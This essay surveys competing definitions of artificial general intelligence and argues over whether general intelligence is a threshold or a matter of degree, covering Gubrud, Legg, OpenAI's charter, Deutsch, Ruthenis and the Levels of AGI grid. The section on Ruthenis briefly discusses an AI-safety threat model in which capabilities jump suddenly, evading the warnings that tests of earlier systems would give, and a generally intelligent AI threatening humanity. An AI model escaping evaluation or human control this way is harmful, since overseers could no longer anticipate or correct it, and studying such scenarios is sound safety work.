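# Is artificial general intelligence a threshold or a matter of degree? Ordinary competence, creative excellence and the definition of AGI

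## What "artificial general intelligence" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Until recently, nearly all AI systems were specialised. A chess program, for example, cannot turn text into speech. An AGI would move between different tasks as a person does, such as reading a contract and learning a new card game. The mission of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, employs a "chief AGI scientist".

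People agree on that much, but they dispute how wide the range has to be, how good "about as well" is, and which people set the standard. The dispute now bears on real systems. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September briefing on the company's GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Other researchers deny that any present system qualifies.

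Some of these people disagree only about what "AGI" means. Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist just mentioned, says in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that when he questions people whose forecasts differ from his, he often finds that they are using another definition. In some cases, he agrees with them about what is going to happen. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusion of consensus", in which the term has become so familiar that people assume they share its meaning.

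### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not hold back. Gubrud meant machines that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. Replacement was central to his argument because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and a military machine that could do without them would escape those limits. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind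 paper co-written by Legg, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a general theory of intelligence than it was.

The AI researchers who made the term common had not heard of Gubrud's paper. Around 2001, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested putting the word "general" in the name. (Goertzel remembers this as happening in 2002 or so; Burnell and colleagues give 2001.) The term "strong AI" already existed, but its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess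 champion. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, applied the term to a body of research, the work of people trying to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The book also describes the machines that such research should produce. In the passage that Burnell and colleagues quote, these machines have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were created. The passage does not mention human beings, and it uses learning as a criterion where Gubrud's paper uses a comparison with human workers. It also does not specify how much self-understanding and self-control counts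 as "a reasonable degree".

Legg told Google DeepMind's interviewer that he too had a field of study in mind. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of artifact. A field of study can have vague boundaries, but the question of when AGI will arrive can't be answered until someone defines AGI. Legg now thinks that perhaps he should have defined the term at the start.

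Not everyone in AI liked the new term. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sees it as an attempt to recall the field to its original goal after years of work on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research when the term was new, called it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems, some of which later helped advance the whole field.

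### Three definitions in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, an ability such as following a joke matters only if someone pays for it. A system that needs supervision at every step does not qualify, however brilliant it is, and neither does one that only matches human workers. "Most" is harder to apply because it could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. The charter does not limit the work to desk jobs, so nursing and bricklaying presumably count.

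Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that economic value is a contentious goal for research because it reduces scientific and social considerations to one metric. This is an objection to AGI as a goal, and someone could accept it and still find the definition clear. A related problem does affect the definition. If pay determines which work counts, a large enough change in wages could make a system an AGI without any change to the system. OpenAI has also varied its wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining the term.

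Legg's own definition compares the machine with ordinary people and leaves out economic value. He says an AGI is a machine that can do, at a minimum, "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a machine meeting a lower standard could still fail at things anyone would expect of a person, while a much higher standard would exclude many people, even though we consider people generally intelligent. He explained how he arrived at the human standard in an earlier interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. His doctoral work had sought a purely mathematical measure of intelligence, but the mathematics did not determine how much each task should count. Human intelligence in a human sort of environment seemed to him the natural basis for that weighting.

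His test for AGI has two stages. Examiners first give the system a large battery of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to search for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may look inside the machine. If the team finds none, the system is an AGI for most practical purposes. This standard is stricter than the one we apply to people, since many individuals cannot do something that people typically can, such as mental arithmetic, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

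Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a third definition in 2025: AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency at them. This definition changes the reference group, the people with whom the system is compared. For their proposed tests, Burnell and colleagues similarly chose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They reason that real situations call for knowledge and abilities that develop fully only in adulthood and that schooling usually sharpens. Their sample would differ little from the general adult population in places where nearly everyone finishes secondary school, but it would differ a good deal from the adult population of the world as a whole.

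The same system can be an AGI under one of the three definitions and not under the other two. Imagine an office system that works through a computer without supervision. It writes software, settles insurance claims, drafts contracts and prepares accounts better than the people who do this work for a living, and such work makes up sixty per cent of the economy however one counts it. But it retains nothing overnight, so someone who teaches it a card game on Monday has to explain the rules again on Tuesday. This system is an AGI under OpenAI's charter, but it fails Legg's definition and falls short of a well-educated adult, because nearly anybody can remember a card game until the next day.

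Now suppose that its makers rebuild it. The new version remembers, and it can do every cognitive thing that people typically can, though only about as well as they do. It writes a passable letter and loses its way in school algebra, and no firm would choose it over a trained accountant. The verdicts change places:

| Definition | Office system as first built | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | Not AGI |
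| Typical person | Not AGI | AGI |
| Well-educated adult | Not AGI | Not AGI |

These definitions are therefore not lenient and strict versions of one idea. The two human comparisons roughly nest, since a system that matches a well-educated adult across the board will also match a typical one. But the economic definition is neither stricter nor more lenient than either of them. The forgetful version is also plausible, since Legg's list of the weaknesses of late-2025 AI systems began with learning new skills over an extended period.

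### Generality and performance

The phrase "as capable as a person" combines two things, generality and performance. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. Its performance is therefore superhuman, but it has almost no generality. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), compares it with the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. These models were barely articulate, but users could give them almost any kind of request in words and get some sort of answer.

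Neither performance nor generality is enough on its own. If performance were enough, a calculator would be an AGI, and so would AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Legg uses AlphaFold to explain why the field needed a new term, because it is certainly "advanced AI" but is very narrow. A program that answered every question badly would qualify if only generality mattered. Some people come close to accepting that. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, for example, told Musser that AGI arrived with the early, clumsy language models. Most definitions require some of each quality, and the Levels of AGI, a grading scheme that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, rates systems on both.

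Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight senses of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and whether it copes with material unlike anything in its training. The most important distinction for AGI is between having many skills and being able to learn new ones. A system with only ten skills that can learn more is general in a way that a system with a thousand fixed skills is not. Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes learning in its definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter does not, though a worker who couldn't learn would not outperform others for long in most jobs.

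### Superintelligence and consciousness

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A calculator does not qualify because it lacks this generality. In Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg places superintelligence at the top of a scale that starts with minimal AGI, his name for a system that meets the typical-person definition. The next level is full AGI, which covers everything that human minds have shown themselves capable of, including new theories in physics, symphonies and great literature. Legg says that he has tried several times to define superintelligence properly and that every attempt had significant problems.

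Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul. OpenAI's description of AGI as "generally smarter than humans" adds to the confusion with superintelligence, since a system on a par with a typical adult is not generally smarter than humans.

In 1997 Gubrud gave a substantive reason to expect superhuman machines soon after human-level ones. A machine that only equalled a person could work without rest, draw directly on fast processors and databases, and be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. This is hard to dispute for the quantity of work, but it is less clear that it holds for quality. A million copies of a competent draughtsman would produce a great many drawings, but might not produce one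 that a museum would want.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question, because OpenAI, Legg and Hendrycks all define AGI by what a system can do. Gubrud wrote that his machines would not have to be "conscious" so long as they did the work. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and take no position on the mechanism behind it. The entries in the table above would be the same even if a machine without experience does not really think, as a philosopher may hold. The "self-understanding" in Goertzel and Pennachin's book comes closest to an exception, but it need only mean accurate knowledge of one's own abilities and limits.

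### What remains in dispute

Even with superintelligence and consciousness set aside, people disagree about what sort of property AGI is. On the threshold view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. On the graded view, general intelligence comes in degrees, along one dimension or several. On the task-relative view, a system is general only with respect to a stated set of tasks, with stated weights and conditions, so "is this AGI?" has no answer until someone specifies them. Some people combine these views. Legg describes levels but uses a pass-or-fail test for the lowest one. Goertzel, who popularized the term, concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general and that some are just more general than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because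 different problems need different abilities, and these can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly.

The other dispute is about creative excellence, meaning original work at or above the level of the best human practitioners. Legg leaves it out of minimal AGI because the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein. He includes it in full AGI because building a machine with ordinary competence, able to do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, would not prove that its builders know how to achieve creative excellence. After trying Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Most people do not write great poems either, so this is an objection to calling Astra AGI only if AGI requires such a spark.

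Legg's forecast also assumes that machines will reach ordinary competence before they can do great work. He gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Machines have not always developed in that order. Calculators were superhuman at arithmetic decades before any computer could hold a conversation. The order seems natural, perhaps because people become competent before they do great work.

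## The case that general intelligence is all or nothing

The simplest way to make AGI all or nothing is to define it that way. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *AGI is Here* argued that the term has meaning only in contrast to narrow AI, so an AGI "can't have exceptions". On this view, a system is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. Legg's test also disqualifies a machine for a single failure. But a definition can put a pass mark on any scale, as the law does when it makes people adults at eighteen even though they mature gradually.

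Some defenders of the threshold view think a system becomes generally intelligent all at once, when it acquires a particular feature. David Deutsch thinks this feature is the ability to create explanations, Thane Ruthenis thinks it is a mechanism for handling new concepts, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig think it is language. They disagree about whether any machines are generally intelligent yet.

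### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, starts from a fact about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. One table gives a machine that adds, another a machine that puts names in order. Turing showed that some tables make a machine universal, meaning that it can take a description of any other such machine as input and imitate it step by step. A laptop is universal too, apart from its finite memory, which is why it can run a chess program or a word processor without any change to its circuits. A pocket calculator isn't universal, however long it runs. Once a machine is universal, better hardware gives it only more speed and memory.

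In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that many systems reach universality in a jump. Roman numerals need either new symbols or ever longer rows of M's as numbers grow. Ten digits and the rule that a digit's position determines its value are enough to write any number. Whoever completed that system may only have wanted easier bookkeeping.

He applied the idea to minds in the book and again in an essay, "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in an abridged version. His argument runs roughly as follows:

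1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can emulate any physical process, including whatever a human brain does.
2. People are universal explainers. Given enough time and memory, a person could understand anything that any other being could understand.
3. The ability to create explanations has no halfway state.
4. An AGI is a program with this ability.
5. So a program either is an AGI or has nothing of general intelligence in it.

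An explanation in this sense is an account of what is out there and why. For example, apples fall because space-time is curved. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks people arrive at such accounts by guessing, then criticising and testing their guesses, rather than by extracting them from observations. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) uses Popper's phrase "bold conjectures" for scientific theories. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* records a talk in which Deutsch concluded that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

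The first premise is the most secure. John Searle objected that people have always compared the mind to their latest machine, such as the steam engine or the telegraph, and that the computer is one more metaphor. Deutsch replies that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics. If he is right, AGI is possible, but it might still come in degrees.

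The second premise, that people can understand anything understandable, is more open to challenge. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some truths are as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers that if a concept required special brain hardware, that hardware could only be another kind of computer, so we could build a substitute and attach it to ourselves. He concedes that no experiment could refute his view. He holds it because every particular claim that something is beyond us seems to him a bad explanation that could equally well rule out anything.

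Patel challenges the same premise by asking whether the least literate Americans could have invented quantum computing. By his figures, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is what they have learned and what they want. He gives the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak.

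This reply may save the premise. But if someone can be a universal explainer and go a whole lifetime without explaining anything an examiner would notice, then knowing that a person or machine is a universal explainer lets us predict very little about what they will do.

The threshold view depends on the claim that explanatory creativity has no halfway state, which does not follow from the universality of computers. A phone is a universal computer whether it is running a calculator app or, some day, an AGI. The difference is in the program, and Deutsch insists that nobody knows what an AGI program would have to do, so he can't show that the ability is indivisible by examining it. Even computing has grades below universality. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether brackets match when they nest to any depth. Adding a simple stack for storing symbols makes this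 possible but does not make the machine universal.

Deutsch argues from a comparison with animals. Patel asks him about a cat that climbs onto a countertop and leaps at a door handle, never having seen another cat do so, which looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch attributes it to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit between trees it has never seen. He says this isn't creativity, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He adds that a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself until it gets out, since it has no notion of making matters briefly worse in order to make them better, and that no animal can sit by a campfire and tell a story about a wolf.

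Read literally, this criterion would also exclude people. If a program can emulate a brain, two copies of a person in identical circumstances will also do the same thing, and "Creative Blocks" discusses copies of an AGI that execute identical steps. Deutsch presumably means that the wolf was born with its knowledge and created none of it. He may be right about wolves, but his claim about the cat is a guess about its ancestry, and Patel said he had trouble imagining the ancestral setting that would have taught cats about door handles.

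Deutsch also argues from genetics. He thinks apes have no hint of the ability, so the information that gives it to humans must fit into the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Perhaps, he writes, "just a single idea" is missing. A reader replied in the forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* with a model in which intelligence needs four parts and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth may be small, but it is useless alone, and a programmer who starts with nothing has to build all four. In this model, whoever builds the first three has made a good deal of progress towards AGI, which Deutsch denies.

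### What limited time and memory do to the argument

Deutsch always qualifies his claim of universality with the words "given enough time and memory". He told Patel that only speed and memory capacity limit the programs we can run, and he mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about sixty million billion round trips. Sixty cities allow nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, so even a universal computer would never finish checking them one at a time.

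Explanations raise the same difficulty. One reader in the forum thread proposed a program that generates hypotheses about dark matter at random, works out their consequences and discards those that conflict with the data. He admitted that it would be slow but said it would work. Deutsch could fairly object that agreement with the data is not enough, because endlessly many worthless theories agree with any set of data, and a program that could pick out the good ones would already have the ability in question. But if someone wrote such a program and joined it to the random generator, the result would be a universal explainer by Deutsch's standard, even though the sun would burn out before it produced its first decent idea. Another reader pointed out that an answer has to arrive "while there is still the need for an answer".

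Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, takes the human scientist as his standard, much as Deutsch does, but follows the AI researcher Pei Wang in defining intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. He therefore counts how much data and energy a system needs to adapt. On this account, one system can be more adaptable than another, and an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Bennett accepts that ever more computing power and data will eventually be enough, but he objects to methods that succeed only in the limit.

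Deutsch answers that we can add hardware. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking, and the difference disappears. This is reasonable about speed and memory in the long run, but faster thinking doesn't always get us data sooner. A physician with a new theory of a slow disease still has to wait to see what happens to patients. And people who ask whether a present system is an AGI are asking about what it can do now. Legg's examiners have a month or two, so a system that needed ten thousand years to write a competent letter would fail his test, and a system's speed could fall anywhere between that and ten minutes. Deutsch may have identified a real all-or-nothing property, but a system could have it and be useless, and the definitions of AGI in use are about what systems can get done.

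Deutsch has accepted one practical test for general intelligence. In September 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Altman, speaking from Berlin, asked him over a live link to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the theory physicists still lack to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model would also be able to tell the story of how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The choice of problem matters to him as much as the solution. He says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people to be general intelligences by telling their story.

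Windows Central's report on the exchange raises the objection that a machine could solve this one problem and be no good at much else. The objection is decisive for anyone who defines AGI by breadth. Deutsch can resist it because, if explanatory creativity has no partial form, one clear case is enough to show that the machine could acquire the other human abilities. His acceptance of the test therefore depends on his third premise and can't be evidence for it. Failing the test wouldn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, since almost everyone alive would fail it and Deutsch counts them all as universal explainers.

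### A mechanism that switches on

Writers on AI safety have a related argument with more engineering in it. They want to know whether what researchers learn from today's systems will still hold for an AGI, and the answer depends partly on whether general intelligence arrives by degrees. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, thinks that it does not. A system is an AGI or it isn't, "with nothing in-between". His reasoning goes like this:

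1. People can model any kind of system they come across, by forming new concepts for it.
2. They do this with a single mechanism, which can take any new concept, including one formed a moment ago, and plan with it.
3. A system has this mechanism or lacks it.
4. A system that lacks it can adapt only in ways that its training has already laid down, however many skills it has.
5. So general intelligence is binary, and a system's abilities will rise steeply once the mechanism takes charge.

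To illustrate the mechanism, Ruthenis imagines that you have completely forgotten tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. You notice that the centre square is part of more lines than any other, so you have a strategy before your first move, without having played thousands of imaginary games. You then win easily. An animal, in his view, has to try things and see what happens.

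Ruthenis illustrates the fourth premise by telling a language model that a nonsense word equals minus one, then asking for three plus the word. The model answers "2". It can handle the new variable because it has already processed thousands of others and has a slot ready for it. He suspected that the language models of 2023 did everything this way, with slots at increasingly abstract levels for equations, mathematical reasoning and an author's style. They would have slots for nearly everything people have thought of, but no way to make a new kind of slot.

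The best reply came from a commenter under the post, who challenged the premise that one mechanism makes the difference. Ruthenis compares general intelligence with universality in Turing's sense, but the threshold for universality is extremely low. Computer scientists have built universal machines with a single instruction, and being universal doesn't make a machine good at anything. Perhaps cognition is similar, and even the small neural networks of 1995 were already past the threshold. All the interesting progress would then come from gradually accumulating concepts, methods and facts. The commenter added that researchers once thought logic, planning, strategic games and language each required some core of general intelligence, but engineers found a way to do one after another without it. The commenter also recommends "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson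 that makes fun of the hope for one grand theory that would make everything better at once.

On this view, people differ from other animals mainly through language and culture, which let each generation start with what earlier ones worked out. Ruthenis answers that culture needs the mechanism, because hearing the rules of a game is useless unless you can plan with concepts you have only heard described. He also argues that if people were not fully general, we should expect to see octopuses carry out successful plans that we could never make sense of, and we don't. The commenter replied that an animal without language can't receive the rules of a game, so its failure at tic-tac-toe is no evidence that it lacks a planning mechanism. The commenter added that we may understand octopuses because people have spent centuries working out how things work.

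Neither of them could name an observation that would settle the matter. Nearly everyone who can plan with new concepts also grew up with a language, and nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal without one. A machine could in principle have language without the mechanism, but Ruthenis's account makes this hard to establish too. He allows for a "weak" AGI, in which the mechanism exists but has few resources and seldom controls what the system does, much as modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. He says nobody could tell such a system from a very good collection of ordinary skills by observing it from the outside.

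The two views differ on how abruptly abilities will arrive. Ruthenis expects a long period in which the parts of the mechanism form without visible effect, then a steep rise across many fields together, possibly within a single training run. He compares this with grokking, in which a neural network makes almost no progress on new examples for a long time and then suddenly begins to solve them. Tests of earlier systems would therefore give little warning. If ability instead accumulates from many partial skills, some may still arrive suddenly, but they will arrive at different times, roughly in the order in which developers find the data and training methods for them. Tests of this year's system will then give a fair idea of what next year's can do. It is also possible that the threshold is real but low, in which case general intelligence is all or nothing but nothing dramatic happens when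 a system crosses it.

Ruthenis did make one prediction that we can compare with events. He wrote that an AI research assistant would either fall short of AGI and contribute nothing new, or be an AGI and threaten humanity's existence. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, and humanity has survived. He could say that those systems are weak AGIs, or that the new results were close enough to old ones for ready-made slots to cover them. We can't rule out either reply, because his threshold depends on a system's internal workings and nobody yet knows how to detect it there. The threshold is therefore of little use for deciding whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

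### Language as an AGI-complete task

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, put the threshold where anyone can see it, and they think that machines crossed it some years ago. Their argument appeared in 2023, in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. With a point that Agüera y Arcas has since added, it comes to this:

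1. A system that does only the tasks its engineers had in mind is narrow, even if there are many of them.
2. Language is different from other tasks, because a system that masters it gains a capacity for tasks of every kind.
3. Large language models have learned language, and they do competent work on tasks that nobody trained them for.
4. So these models have crossed from narrow to general intelligence, and what remains is improvement.

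Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, a phrase modelled on a term from the theory of computation. A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and one can translate every other problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for solving it gives a fast method for solving them all. By analogy, no system could master an AGI-complete task without general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter once wrongly expected chess to be such a task, thinking that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at it. Language is a better candidate because it allows something like the translation that the mathematical term requires. One can put a legal question, a bug in a program or a recipe into words and read the answer in words, but one cannot give the legal question to a chess program.

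No one has proved that this translation preserves everything important, as a mathematician would have to, and it covers only what can be put into words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept the second limit. They claim that language models are competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as it can be posed and answered in natural language and the result can be measured, which excludes skills like riding a bicycle.

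Another objection comes from people with brain damage. Some can no longer speak or understand words but still play chess, do mathematics or compose music, so language is evidently one human faculty among several. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are built differently, with no clean separation between their linguistic abilities and their reasoning. His reply is partly fair, since the patients show that a mind can reason without language, while he claims that a machine can't master language without learning to reason. But the patients do remove one reason to believe his claim, the idea that language and reasoning go together in humans.

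Tests of visual judgment give a rough check on how much other ability comes with a command of language. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes a benchmark called Humanity's Sixth Sense, with 522 questions about what pictures and video clips imply but don't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People answer 93.1 per cent correctly at the first attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the AI systems, manages 53.6 per cent. So Astra has a very strong command of language but lacks ordinary visual judgment. Clark is more impressed that today's language models can do so much of a job which many people expected to need a different, specialised kind of system. Astra's developers also trained it on images, so its score can't show what language does alone.

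The third premise is that the models do things nobody trained them for. The main evidence is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the request itself. A user can make up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, explain it in one sentence and ask for examples, even though no engineer prepared the model for this task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see a "meaningful discontinuity" here between narrow and general systems, and they compare the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and short of memory, but users could program it for any kind of calculation, which they could not do with its predecessors. Every later computer is better at the same thing. In a post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, Norvig wrote that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", just as powered flight had arrived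 at Kitty Hawk in 1903.

Yet they also write that general intelligence needs "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", and that it is continuous. They draw here on work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argued that many apparent leaps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test counts only fully correct five-digit answers, and a model's chances of getting each digit right are independent. If it gets single digits right half the time, it scores 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent. The model has improved steadily, but someone who sees only the test scores will think it suddenly learned arithmetic.

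The discontinuity and the scorecard are compatible. The discontinuity lies in who chooses the tasks, which is a difference in kind. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance, while any user can give a language model a task in a sentence, and a chess program does not get closer to that by playing better chess. The scorecard measures how many of those tasks the model does acceptably, which is a matter of degree. The hard case for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is the first language models, which accepted any request but did most of them badly. If accepting the request is enough, those models were AGIs, as Agüera y Arcas is willing to say. If the work has to be competent, somebody must decide how competent and on how many tasks, and the arithmetic example suggests that no jump in performance will mark the threshold. The problem did not arise for ENIAC, because its answers were normally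 correct.

Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, accepts that the models are broad but denies that this makes them generally intelligent. He complains to Musser that they have to take in the entire internet and use vast amounts of computing power to answer even the simplest query. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better.

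Agüera y Arcas and Norvig anticipated objections like this one. They distinguish empirical criticisms, which are doubts that a certain method will work, from prescriptive ones, which are demands that an AGI be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. They reject prescriptive criticisms because they think passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. Insofar as Bach is complaining about how much text a model was trained on, his objection looks prescriptive. We don't mark down a good doctor for having studied longer than her colleagues. Bach also sets his standard so far above the human level that no person would meet it.

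A stronger version of the objection concerns learning after training. Bennett argues that current methods need far too many examples, which makes them weak in new situations, where few examples exist and a general intelligence should be strong. In-context learning is a partial answer, since a model can pick up equiantonyms from one sentence. We could measure how far this ability goes by teaching a person and a machine the same unfamiliar card game and counting the hands each needs before playing it decently. If the person needs five and the machine needs fifty, the machine is a much worse learner, but it has still learned the game.

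## The case that general intelligence comes in degrees

If general intelligence comes in degrees, as skill at learning card games does, we need a way to measure how much of it a system has. The best-known is the Levels of AGI framework.

### The Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, from Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Legg, and it published the final version in 2024. It concluded that a definition of AGI should follow six principles:

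1. It concerns what a system can do, whatever process goes on inside.
2. It covers both generality and performance.
3. It requires cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. It concerns what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Its tests resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
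6. It describes stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The first principle excludes the thresholds that Deutsch and Ruthenis propose, since both depend on what goes on inside a system. A machine that could practise law would get credit for that ability under the fourth principle, even where the law bars it from practising. The sixth principle is modelled on the engineers' scale of driving automation, which runs from cars with no automation to cars that need no driver anywhere. The scale lets people discuss the rules for each kind of car without first agreeing on when a car becomes "self-driving".

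The scheme is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate general systems from narrow ones, which are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
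| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system that translates from Turkish is compared with people who know Turkish, so the Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds. Hardly anyone is as good as the average translator, the average programmer and the average tax adviser all at once. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI corresponds best to Legg's definition. But Legg's "minimal AGI", a machine that could do only what people typically can, could not translate Turkish at all.

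"Levels of AGI" rated the language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The ratings describe what a system can do at its best. DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, was rated Expert because it drew better than most people can. The paper suggests that it was probably only Competent in practice, since most users didn't know how to word their requests.

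### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

A general system earns a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. Suppose examiners compare an imaginary system with skilled adults on ten of them:

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 99 |
| Finding the bugs in a program | 97 |
| Summarising medical research | 95 |
| Preparing a tax return | 93 |
| Answering customers' complaints | 92 |
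| Writing a press release | 91 |
| Tutoring a child in fractions | 70 |
| Scheduling a building project | 60 |
| Reading engineering drawings | 55 |
| Learning unfamiliar software from its manual | 20 |

Six of the ten scores are at or above the 90th percentile, so the system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half. If it has to reach a level on nine of the ten tasks, it is a Competent AGI. If it has to do so on all ten, the last score makes it an Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

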